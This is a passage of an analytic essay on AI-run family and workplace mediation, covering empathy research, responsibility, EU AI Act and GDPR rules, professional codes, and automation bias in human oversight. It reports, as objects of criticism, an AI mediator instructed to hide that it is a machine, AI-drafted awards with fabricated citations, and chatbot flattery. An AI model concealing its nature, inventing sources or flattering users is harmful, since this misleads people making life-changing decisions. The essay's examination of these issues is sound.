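Weizenbaum thought delegating therapy to a machine was wrong even if the machine performed well. Surgeons have to distance themselves from a patient while cutting, he wrote, but nobody should encourage patients to see themselves as mere objects, and he feared that machine therapy would do so. He compared it to a prefrontal lobotomy, which "cures" some disorders but does too much harm. McCarthy answered that if a lobotomy destroys essential parts of someone's personality, it doesn't cure them. In other words, a proper test of a treatment would count the harm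 it does. He asked whether it would be immoral to develop a psychiatric program with medicine's usual precautions.

McCarthy has the better argument about harm to individuals. Researchers could ask Mara and Jon afterwards whether they felt treated as just another case. But Weizenbaum also feared a slow change in how a culture thinks about people, and a trial with a few hundred couples would not detect that. His fear is reasonable, but it applies to many technologies and gives little guidance about mediation.

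The argument also fits mediation less well than it fits judging. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. A mediator, unlike a judge, leaves the choice to the parties. A machine mediator that respected self-determination would therefore leave the choosing to Mara and Jon, and choosing is what Weizenbaum most wanted people to keep. Only his claim that respect, understanding and love "are not technical problems" still applies.

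### A listener who could be moved

Imagine that Jon finally says, in a caucus, that he gave in because he is frightened. A machine and a human mediator might reply with exactly the same words. According to the recognition argument, it still matters which of them he told:

1. People in a dispute want someone to hear them, as well as help with settling.
2. To hear someone in this sense, a listener must be capable of being moved, for example by feeling sorry for Jon or being troubled by what he says.
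3. A machine cannot be moved, because it has no feelings.
4. Therefore Jon misses something he wants if he tells a machine, however good its replies are.

Whether a machine could ever have feelings is disputed, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that today's machines don't.

Experiments confirm that many people care whether a human is listening. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received replies about their own emotional situations. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They valued these replies less if they suspected the supposed human had used AI. The label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.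 Participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot could answer at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

The quality of a message can offset the effect of knowing that an AI wrote it. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) reports that AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but that people felt less heard once they realised the source was an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people who knew the true source felt equally heard by both. Knowing the source had a larger effect with therapy transcripts. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* reports that human transcripts scored much higher than AI ones once raters knew which was which.

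Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report three experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Participants imagined themselves in situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died, then picked a human or an AI to respond. They picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet rated the AI's responses higher. The difference was more than 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale when student research assistants had written the human responses, but about 0.2 when the researchers used human responses chosen for their quality, some of them by trained crisis responders. A professional mediator would probably be closer to the crisis responders than to the students.

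Labelling advice as AI-written does not always make people rate it much lower. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for quality and people's advice scored 3.58. Telling raters that an AI had written a text lowered its score only slightly, and the difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. These raters judged advice about an invented break-up, whereas the people in Rubin and colleagues' studies had described their own situations, so the source may matter more to people when the problem is their own. GPT-4's advice also scored no higher than people's on whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences, which was the question closest to the recognition argument.

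These results show that many people prefer a human listener, but not that they are right to. The preference could be a prejudice that fades as people get used to machines. High ratings wouldn't refute the argument either. If Jon wrongly believes that a person heard him, he may be satisfied with the conversation and still have missed what he wanted from it.

A better reply is that mediators perform sympathy too. A mediator on her fifth quarrel of the day may say something kind without feeling it. She must also stay impartial, which limits how far she can let Jon's story move her. Usually, the person Jon most needs to move is Mara. A machine that got Mara to listen would give him more recognition than a human mediator who listened kindly but couldn't get her to do the same. This reply works well for couples who can safely talk to each other, but badly if Jon is afraid of Mara, because then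 the mediator may be the only person in the process he can tell.

Some people would also rather talk to a listener that can't judge them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies in which 3,341 people received support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. People were less afraid of being judged when the support came from an AI, and this improved their well-being. The researchers measured the effects immediately and only by asking people, and warn that the results may not extend to serious emotional difficulties. Still, Jon might find it easier to tell a machine that he is afraid of Mara, just as the health workers in Zimbabwe reported more partner violence on a tablet than on paper.

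That comfort depends on his believing that the machine isn't judging him. If a machine mediator scores his fear and sends a note to its supervisor, it is assessing him, and he should know this before he relaxes. Provided people are told this, the recognition argument is a good reason to offer a human mediator to those who want one, but a poor reason to refuse a machine to those who prefer it.

### "I understand how hard this is"

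When a human mediator says this without meaning it, most people would call it politeness, or at worst a white lie. It is less clear what to call it when a machine produces the same sentence. A lie is usually a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. A language model may have no beliefs, in which case it can't lie. But the company that runs it can deceive people through it, as a shop can with a misleading price tag. The argument goes like this:

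1. The sentence encourages Jon to believe that someone knows what he is going through and cares about it.
2. No one does, because only a machine is reading his messages.
3. The company knows this, and benefits from the trust that Jon's belief creates.
4. It is wrong to gain someone's trust through a false belief, especially when they are deciding how much to reveal.

According to Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), Weizenbaum regarded a computer's pretended sympathy as a deception that made a potentially transformative conversation alienating. Wenger and colleagues explain that others reject the distinction between "fake" and "true" empathy and think it matters more whether the recipient feels comforted.

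If Jon thinks a person is typing, the objection succeeds. His comfort doesn't excuse the deception, because some of that comfort depends on the false belief. Rubin and colleagues found that the same message works better under a human name, so a company might be tempted to hide its machine. Hiding the machine in a real dispute, or admitting to it only when asked, as in Bergen and Kraus's experiment, would be wrong even if no law required disclosure, because Jon can't decide freely what to reveal if he wrongly thinks he is talking to a person.

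If Jon is told that "I understand" comes from a machine, he can read it as a conventional phrase, like the printed verse in a sympathy card. He can also take it to mean only that the machine has followed what he said, which it can demonstrate by restating his point.

But disclosure doesn't solve everything. Some people who knew that ELIZA was a program still became emotionally involved with it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on flattery, labelling a reply as AI-written did not significantly reduce the reply's influence. Jon may read a notice at the start of the chat and forget it by the time he starts to talk about his marriage an hour later.

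A company could avoid most of this by having the machine not claim to have feelings. The machine might write, "You would be moving out of your home and losing the dog in the same month. Have I got that right?" This shows attention to what Jon said, and he can correct it. The messages would probably lose little of their effect, because once people know an AI wrote a message, they discount its expressions of shared feeling and care the most.

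A human mediator who sends sympathetic messages drafted by a machine, as *LLMediator* allows, faces a more awkward choice about whether to disclose it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI less empathic than advice labelled as human, and no more empathic than advice labelled as purely AI. If this also holds for mediation, mediators who disclose the machine's help would seem no more empathic for checking and rewriting every draft than for letting the machine write everything. Even careful mediators would then have a reason to hide that help. The simplest solution is to use the machine for summaries and draft terms, and to write the sympathetic sentences oneself.

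### Who answers for a mistake?

Good mediators make mistakes, so a machine that merely equals them will too. Suppose it accepts Jon's "fine, whatever you want", he loses the home, and a year later it turns out that he was afraid. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the difficulty of blaming anyone for this kind of harm in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Applied to mediation, his argument runs as follows:

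1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they can foresee and control.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully foresee or control it.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore no one is responsible for some of the harm it does.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or live with the responsibility gap. Berry quotes a related warning from Weizenbaum in 1972 that no human would be responsible any longer for "what the machine says", which would leave people with no basis for challenging it.

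The best reply is that institutions often answer for things they could not foresee in detail. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake, and in many places a dog's owner is liable for a bite she had no reason to expect. If testing shows that a mediation service's machine misses 30 coerced couples in every thousand, the service can foresee that the machine will misread people like Jon, though not that Jon will be one of them. It chose to use the machine anyway, so it can owe him an explanation, compensation and help in reopening the agreement, even if no employee did anything wrong.

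Courts can already hold people responsible for work they delegate to a machine. Morga Bello (2026) describes a Quebec case, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in which a court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because the arbitrator had delegated the reasoning to AI. Every legal citation in the award was fabricated. The use of AI left no gap in responsibility, because the arbitrator had accepted the job and issued the award.

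Holding providers to account is harder in mediation. Anyone can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist, but a settlement contains no reasoning to check, and the company will say that Jon agreed because he signed it. So providers can be held to account only if they accept responsibility beforehand, keep adequate records, and give someone the power to reopen a case. A mediator who is supposed to answer for a machine also needs enough information from the program to accept responsibility for its output, as Buchanan argued in 1976.

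Even then, Jon may not get the recognition that a human mediator could give him. The mediator could say, "I should have asked you again," and regret it. The company's representative can apologise, but may never have heard of him before he complained. This loss is real, but people harmed by a hospital or a bank often have to accept it too.

### Skills that fade with disuse

Even if a machine performs well, relying on it may weaken people's own moral skills. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed this objection in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She treats moral abilities, such as noticing what a situation calls for and responding well, as skills that people acquire through practice. If technology takes away the occasions for practice, people may lose these skills or never acquire them, and they need them far beyond the task the machine took over. The objection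 becomes stronger as machines improve, because people rely more on a machine that seldom fails.

Mediators learn much of their work on the job, so if machines take the straightforward cases and leave people the hard ones, new mediators will face violent or deadlocked couples without having practised on easier ones. Experienced mediators may also get worse at noticing fear if they spend most of their time approving a machine's work. A service could prevent this by reserving some ordinary cases for people, though this would reduce the savings from automation.

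The parties also stand to lose. Mara and Jon will have to settle things between themselves after the mediation ends, especially if they share the dog. If a machine softens all of Mara's messages, she may never learn to write a civil one, and Jon may never learn to tell her what he wants. Front Porch Republic argues more generally that friction is essential to forming wisdom, virtue and love.

Friction can also hurt people. A couple who fight in court for two years mostly get practice in fighting. Most people rarely separate and many never see a mediator, so a machine would often replace silence or litigation rather than a useful lesson. Vallor allows that technology can also improve moral skills, and a machine mediator could be designed to do so, for example by helping Mara and Jon less as they improve. Nobody has followed couples long enough to know which effect is larger. Researchers could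 find out by checking how couples handle their next disagreement without the machine.

### The people who have no mediator

The case for delegation deserves the same scrutiny as the case against it. It also has premises:

1. Many people in serious disputes get no mediator, or wait a long time for one.
2. Delay and conflict harm them and their children.
3. Governments are unlikely to pay for enough human mediators.
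4. A machine could help these people as well as a mediator could.
5. Therefore withholding it harms them, and the other objections would have to outweigh that harm.

Jason Ward made a detailed version of this case in *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada*, published in August 2026 in CBA National, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine. More than 278,500 family cases were active in Canada's civil courts the previous year, nearly a third of the total. By some counts, up to 80% of the people in them had no lawyer. Families wait months to see a judge and often years for a trial, and a contested case routinely costs tens of thousands of dollars. Ward thinks most of these families need structure, time and information more than they need a judge, and that a shortage of neutral people's time holds them up.

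He proposes a free public system, hosted by the courts, that would work like this:

1. Each spouse fills in a sworn statement alone and goes through safety screening.
2. The machine records what they already agree on and narrows down the rest.
3. For each open question, it tells both spouses what the law says and what a court would realistically decide, and it may suggest options based on similar cases.
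4. If they agree, it drafts a complete separation agreement, with the legal basis for every clause.
5. If they don't, a judge takes over with a record of what they have agreed and what remains.

A human supervisor would watch for trouble throughout, and either spouse could have a lawyer review every proposal. Urgent cases would go straight to a judge.

Much of this is feasible. Ward points to amica, an Australian service that uses AI to help separating couples divide property and arrange parenting, and that has helped more than 17,000 couples since 2020. That figure measures demand, but not whether the agreements were fair or whether frightened people gave too much away. His system would also draw only on a verified collection of laws and decisions, so it couldn't invent a case like those in the Quebec award, though it could still misread a real one.

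The proposal is weakest on coercion. Ward admits that professionals miss it and that no checklist reliably catches it. Under his rule, mediation stops whenever a party signals a safety concern, and that party decides whether it resumes. This is a good rule for people who give a signal, but Jon may be too afraid to give one.

The court's prediction could also carry more weight than intended, as the AI's figure did in the talks that Lina saw stall. A spouse without a lawyer may easily mistake a figure from the court's own system for a ruling. If the record passed to the judge included things Jon had said in private, he would have good reason to say very little. The proposal needs to keep private conversations strictly out of the judge's file.

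Ward says human mediators would lose nothing, because the system would take on families they never had time for and send the hardest cases back to the mediators. That may protect their income, but it would create the training problem described above.

None of these problems defeats the case for delegation, and most would shrink if the machine performed as well as assumed. The lack of a human listener seems a minor loss for a couple who would otherwise wait two years in a queue. Some participants would wait weeks for human empathy, but they were not waiting to find out where their children would live.

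### Machines for the poor, people for the rich

A common worry is that rich couples will hire human mediators and lawyers while poor couples get a chatbot. If the chatbot performed as well as a person, poor couples would lose mainly the recognition that comes from a human listener, so anyone who thinks this recognition matters little should worry little about the inequality. In practice, machines make mistakes that good mediators don't, and poorer people would bear more of them.

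The usual reply is that the rich already get people and the poor often get nothing, so refusing the machine would keep the two more equal only by leaving the poor without help. That reply is sound if the alternative is nothing, but governments can provide other help. Singh (2026), in *B.C. expands early resolution program for family law matters*, reported that British Columbia was extending a free early resolution service, which covers parenting, support payments and pets, to 35 more court locations. Ward would start his pilot in the same province, so the pilot should have to test the machine against that service as well as against waiting in the queue.

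His proposal partly answers the worry by making AI mediation a step in every proceeding, whatever the couple's income. But a rich couple can avoid the machine by settling with a private mediator before starting a proceeding. If they do use it, each can pay a lawyer to check its proposals. The inequality would then lie in who has someone to advise them against signing.

A successful machine might also weaken the case for funding human mediators, since a finance minister may see less reason to pay for them once every family has access to some kind of mediation. A machine meant as a stopgap could then become permanent. Publishing how many people ask for a human, how many get one and how long they wait would at least show whether this is happening.

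### Consent when the alternative is no help

Consent can be valid even when the alternatives are bad. A patient with only one available treatment can still consent to it, and a charity that offers a machine mediator to people who would otherwise have none gives them a choice. They need to know that it is a machine, what it records and who can see those records, and they need to be able to leave.

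A government that offers machine mediation also helps determine how bad the alternative is. If it cuts human mediation after introducing the machine, or lets the queue for it grow, it can't cite the number of people who chose the machine as evidence that they wanted it. So a public service needs to keep human mediation available within a reasonable time, as well as ask for consent.

The law would require couples to take part in Ward's system, whether or not they consented. Saskatchewan, British Columbia and Alberta already make separating families try some form of dispute resolution, and Quebec and Ontario require an information session before a couple litigates. Under Ward's system, couples could still reject any settlement. Requiring people to attend is easier to defend when attending costs little and leaving is easy.

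If Jon can leave the automated mediation only by reporting a safety concern, he must first admit to a system he may not trust that he is afraid, and Mara may guess what he said. It would be safer to let either spouse ask for a human mediator at any time, without giving a reason or losing their place in the queue. If enough people asked for one simply because they preferred a person, Mara could infer very little from Jon's request.

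## What do law and professional rules allow?

Neither European law nor the main professional codes forbid machine mediation outright. The European Union's AI Act restricts machines that infer emotion from faces and voices but places few restrictions on those that infer it from typed messages, and most mediation probably falls outside its high-risk category. Professional codes set more requirements, but they apply to mediators, so a company that offers a machine without a human mediator can ignore them.

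### Faces, voices and typed messages

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses and regulates most others lightly. It also covers companies based elsewhere that sell their systems in the EU.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives two reasons for the ban: the science is doubtful, and employees and students have little power to refuse.

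The Commission's guidelines on the ban interpret "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces and job interviews. So if two colleagues meet a mediator by video to settle a quarrel, and software infers from one colleague's face that she is angry, whoever runs the software is almost certainly breaking the law.

If the same colleagues argue in a typed chat, the law apparently allows a model to score every message for anger. The guidelines limit the ban to biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as a face or a voice. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists inferring emotions from written text among the uses that remain legal. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives the example of a program that judges the tone of an article. Scoring an employee in a dispute is far more intrusive, but the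 reason for the exclusion, that written text is not biometric data, applies equally to both.

A court could still decide that the ban covers text, because Article 5(1)(f) itself does not mention biometric data. The limit to biometric data comes from the Act's definition of emotion recognition and from the guidelines, which are not binding, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out.

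Typing style counts as biometric data, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #25*. In a workplace dispute, a program could therefore infer fear from an employee's words but not from how haltingly he typed them. FPF also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a tool with another main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber that can infer emotions. A mediator who brings an automatic note-taker to a workplace dispute would be wise to switch off any emotion inference.

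Software may still report what it observes. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives the example that software may record that a job candidate is smiling but not conclude that the candidate is happy. A careful mediation service would treat text similarly, reporting what Jon wrote instead of labelling him afraid.

The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but FPF reports that they are narrow under the guidelines. The medical exception does not extend to monitoring people for stress or burnout, and the safety exception covers only threats to life and health. A mediator with reason to expect violence between two colleagues might be able to rely on the safety exception, but a service that scanned every face for signs of fear probably could not, because the guidelines require an explicit need.

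Mara and Jon are clients, not employees, so the ban would not protect them even in a video session. CMS gives the example of a call centre, which may use voice recognition to track its customers' emotions but not its employees'. A system that read the couple's faces would be classed as high-risk rather than banned. It still could not track the emotions of a mediator employed by the service, because the mediator would be at work.

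### Does a settlement have legal effects?

Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk AI that helps a judge interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. Point 8(a) of the annex also covers AI used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, meaning procedures outside the courts. Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, limits this to procedures whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

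AI systems that help arbitrators decide cases clearly count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because an arbitration award binds both sides. The American Arbitration Association's system for drafting awards would therefore be high-risk if arbitrators used it in the EU.

Mediation is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) name mediation centres among the bodies that point 8(a) covers. But they exclude AI used in any procedure that ends in a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation. On that reading, a machine could explain the law to Mara and Jon, predict what a court would award and propose a division of their property without being classified as high-risk.

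The reason for the exclusion is weak. According to the draft, a mediated agreement does not generally have binding legal force. But in most countries a signed settlement is a contract, and Mara could sue Jon for breaking it. Under the EU's Mediation Directive, the parties can also have a court make their agreement enforceable, with the same effect as a judgment. The draft mentions this option but leaves legal effects to each country's law, case by case.

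A company could argue that any legal effect comes from the couple's choice and not from the mediation, which fits the draft's wording. But the European Commission also says point 8(a) is meant to protect people equally inside and outside the courts. If Jon loses his home under an enforceable settlement, he needs that protection as much as someone who loses a home in arbitration.

The company has to classify its system before putting it on the market, so it can't wait for a judge to settle the question. Classification depends on what the company intends the system to do. A company that advertises court-ready divorce agreements is therefore taking a bigger legal risk than one that only helps couples agree on an agenda.

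Adding a human mediator doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. If point 8(a) applies, it covers a machine that privately advises a mediator on the law as well as one that writes directly to the couple. Splitting the product into several tools doesn't change the category, because the draft treats tools that work together as one system.

Simpler tools are not classed as high-risk. The European Commission gives examples for courts that probably apply to mediation too. Software that only transcribes a hearing falls outside point 8(a), and software that polishes the style of an existing text is exempt. A tool that summarises or selects the key arguments for a judge may be high-risk. This would matter for a European version of Ward's court-hosted service, which passes a record of the talks to the judge.

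### The duties and their dates

A company that sells a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, test the data behind it, document how it works and register it. An organisation that uses the system must monitor it, keep its logs and put suitable people in charge of it.

Human oversight, required by Article 14, is the duty that matters most to mediation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces the wording, under which people must be able to oversee systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use" in order "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The amount of oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

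*EU AI Act human oversight* notes that the article lists five things the person in charge must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay alert to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Organisations that use the system must give the person supervising it the training, authority and support to do the job. If the Act applied to Mara and Jon's mediation, a supervisor with 40 chats open and no power to pause any of them would not meet this requirement. A supervisor with the required training, authority and support might still not notice Jon's fear.

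These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment that came into force on 27 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III.

The disclosure duties in Article 50 kept their original start date of 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A company whose AI talks directly to people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Bergen and Kraus's experimental mediator, which had instructions not to mention being an AI unless asked, would probably break this rule if a company offered it in the EU today.

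Article 50 also requires organisations to tell people when a system reads their emotions from biometric data. This requirement does not cover typed messages, so under this rule a service could score Jon's chat for fear without telling him. Article 50 also does not seem to cover a mediator who sends sympathetic sentences that a machine drafted, because the couple are then dealing with the mediator.

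### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions, for example if the person explicitly consents, but they can then usually ask for a human to step in and contest the result.

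In mediation, the parties make the main decision themselves. A machine may propose that Mara keeps the home, but the proposal takes effect only if Jon agrees. It is therefore probably not a decision about him in the sense of Article 22, however strongly it influences him. The rule protects people from decisions that others impose by machine, so it does little for someone who agrees out of fear.

Article 22 could still apply to decisions made before or during mediation. If software alone rejects the couple's case as unsafe, or ends their mediation, they may have to go to court instead, which is arguably a serious enough effect for the rule to apply. It may apply even if an employee passes on the software's decision. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A risk score that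 mediation staff always follow looks similar.

The EU added stronger rights for consumer disputes in 2025. According to the European Commission's summary, a dispute body must tell the parties if it uses automated means to decide whether to take a case or how to resolve it. The parties can ask a person to review the outcome. The rules cover simple software as well as AI.

Privacy law may also restrict emotion readings that the AI Act permits. FPF describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data, so a regulator could apply the same principles to a service that scores typed messages, particularly if the service never told the parties it was doing so.

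### Codes written for people

The best-known American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*. The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution are jointly responsible for the 2005 version. It defines mediation as the work of an impartial "third party", which could in principle include a machine, but its duties are written for a person who has a conscience and a professional career.

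The code's first principle is self-determination. It says that mediators can't personally guarantee that each party's choice is free and informed, but that they should, where appropriate, tell the parties they can consult other professionals, which a machine could easily do.

The duty of impartiality is harder to apply to a model. A mediator who can no longer be impartial must withdraw. A model that tends to blame men slightly more than women is unlikely to detect this during a session, so someone else has to test for the bias and withdraw the product if they find it. Under the code, competence often depends on training, experience and cultural understanding. A company can publish its model's test scores instead, but few of those tests resemble divorce mediation.

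The code also forbids mediators from passing on what a party says in private, even indirectly, without that party's consent. A machine that talks to both sides could easily break this rule. Suppose Jon tells it privately that he needs cash by March, and its next proposal has Mara paying him in February. Mara could then guess that he needs the money soon. Human mediators make this mistake too, and a person or a machine can avoid it by asking Jon before using what he said.

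Some laws state more explicitly than the codes that a mediator is a person. About a dozen American states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, which generally keeps what people say in mediation out of later court cases. It defines a mediator as "an individual". If a machine ran the session alone, a court could decide that it wasn't mediation and let Mara's lawyer quote what Jon had typed. The Singapore Convention describes the mediator as "a third person or persons", so a business might not be able to use the treaty to enforce a settlement mediated by a machine.

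Standards for online dispute resolution fit machine mediation better because they address the company that runs the platform. The National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution publish a widely cited set, which calls for platforms to be fair, secure, confidential and open to audit, and for people to oversee the platforms' use of AI. But following these standards is voluntary.

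### What mediation bodies advise

Recent guidance from mediation bodies treats AI as a mediator's tool. *Let People Lead and Let AI Assist* (2025), a newsletter article from AFCC Ontario, compares AI to a recipe book. AI can draft a parenting plan, but the mediator has to adapt it to the family.

The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) gives British family mediators two pages of principles. It doesn't assess particular products, because there are too many and they change too fast. Mediators must check a tool's output manually and get their clients' consent to using it. They should also ask whether the tool creates safeguarding risks or could make them seem biased, and check again whenever the product or its terms change.

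Under the guidance, a mediator's "judgement is always required". A mediator who let a machine run Mara and Jon's session alone would plainly not meet this requirement. The guidance addresses only mediators, so it sets no equivalent requirement for a company that sells a machine mediator directly to couples.

Many couples already use AI without a mediator. In November 2026 the Family Mediation Council urged them "not to rely on AI chatbots for life-changing decisions" (*FMC News Releases*). Its members reported that more separating couples were asking chatbots about parenting, money and property. The council argues that these couples need a trained professional who is accountable for the advice. Mediators have an obvious interest in saying so, but the research on flattery supports them.

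Britain's civil and commercial mediators are at an earlier stage. In summer 2026 the Civil Mediation Council was still surveying them to prepare guidance on AI.

### Who keeps the transcript?

To illustrate the need for that guidance, the Civil Mediation Council published *Where is AI Heading?* (Burns, 2026), in which the mediator Julia Burns describes a mediation where one party was secretly feeding parts of the discussion into an AI and reading out its replies. Points she thought the two sides had agreed, such as the value of a property, kept coming back. The party walked out when the two sides were very close to agreement, and Burns wonders whether the AI had advised it. They settled a few days later, on the other side's last offer.

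Burns describes the AI as another voice in the room that "hadn't signed the confidentiality agreement". She suggests inviting AI into the discussion openly rather than banning it. This would help with trust, but a company would still have a copy of what people said.

Human mediators typically leave a few notes, and many destroy them. A machine mediator can leave a record of every message, including both sides' private conversations, and the scores it gave them. The mediation company may hold one copy and the developer of the underlying model another. The Family Mediation Council warns that many tools also use customers' data for training, and tells mediators to find out where a tool stores data and how it can use that data.

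A confidentiality agreement binds only those who sign it, so any company that handles the data has to make the same promise. Even then, a court may stop the company from deleting data as promised. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case that did not involve those users. The order did not affect customers whose contracts ruled out storing their data, and a mediation service needs that kind of contract.

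Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use those systems must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log doesn't have to contain the whole conversation, so a service could record that the machine sent Jon a message without storing his reply.

But deleting everything would also hurt Jon. If he said a year later that he had agreed out of fear, nobody could check whether the machine had asked him the right questions or pushed him to accept. As a compromise, an independent body could hold an encrypted copy for a fixed period and release it only to a judge if one of the parties challenges the settlement. The Uniform Mediation Act already allows something similar. When someone tries to overturn a mediated agreement, a judge can examine the evidence in private before deciding whether to admit it.

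## What would human oversight have to do?

A person who supervises a machine mediator has to notice its mistakes without overriding its correct judgements. People often fail at both. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, warned that just including a human is unlikely to stop an automated system from harming people (EDPS, 2025).

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) call oversight effective only if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. By that definition, a mediation service has to show that having a supervisor makes bad outcomes rarer, not just that it has assigned one.

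### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches protects people.

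An agency can get round a ban on purely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations don't reliably help either, because they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green also points out that overseers can find it harder to judge a machine's prediction than to make their own.

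Much of the problem is automation bias, which the EU's AI Act expects supervisors to stay alert to. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems that the machine didn't flag. A mediator might approve a draft that thanks Jon for being so flexible, or move on after "fine, whatever you want" because no alert appeared.

Green's evidence predates today's language models, but newer experiments mostly support it. Many of them involve doctors, because researchers can check a diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. Doctors given the model's normal advice scored 84.9%, while those given advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, although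 everyone had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

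The study closest to mediation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), took place during live conversation. Thirteen family doctors talked to simulated patients in 260 consultations, and in some of these an AI listened and displayed suggestions. The doctors did better overall with the AI, listing a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But when the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, while those who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time. This second difference could be due to chance, and the company that makes the assistant took part in the study.

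People also follow biased advice even when they know about the bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 personnel and banking professionals who chose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others got advice from an AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this second group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were just as likely to follow its advice as the first group.

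The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent when experts did a task from their own job. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors had copied the model's content into their notes.

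When a service has a mediator run Mara and Jon's session and glance at a machine's notes, she is still doing the job she is expert in. If it instead has a supervisor skim 40 chats that a machine is running, the supervisor knows less about each couple and has less reason to care about any one of them.

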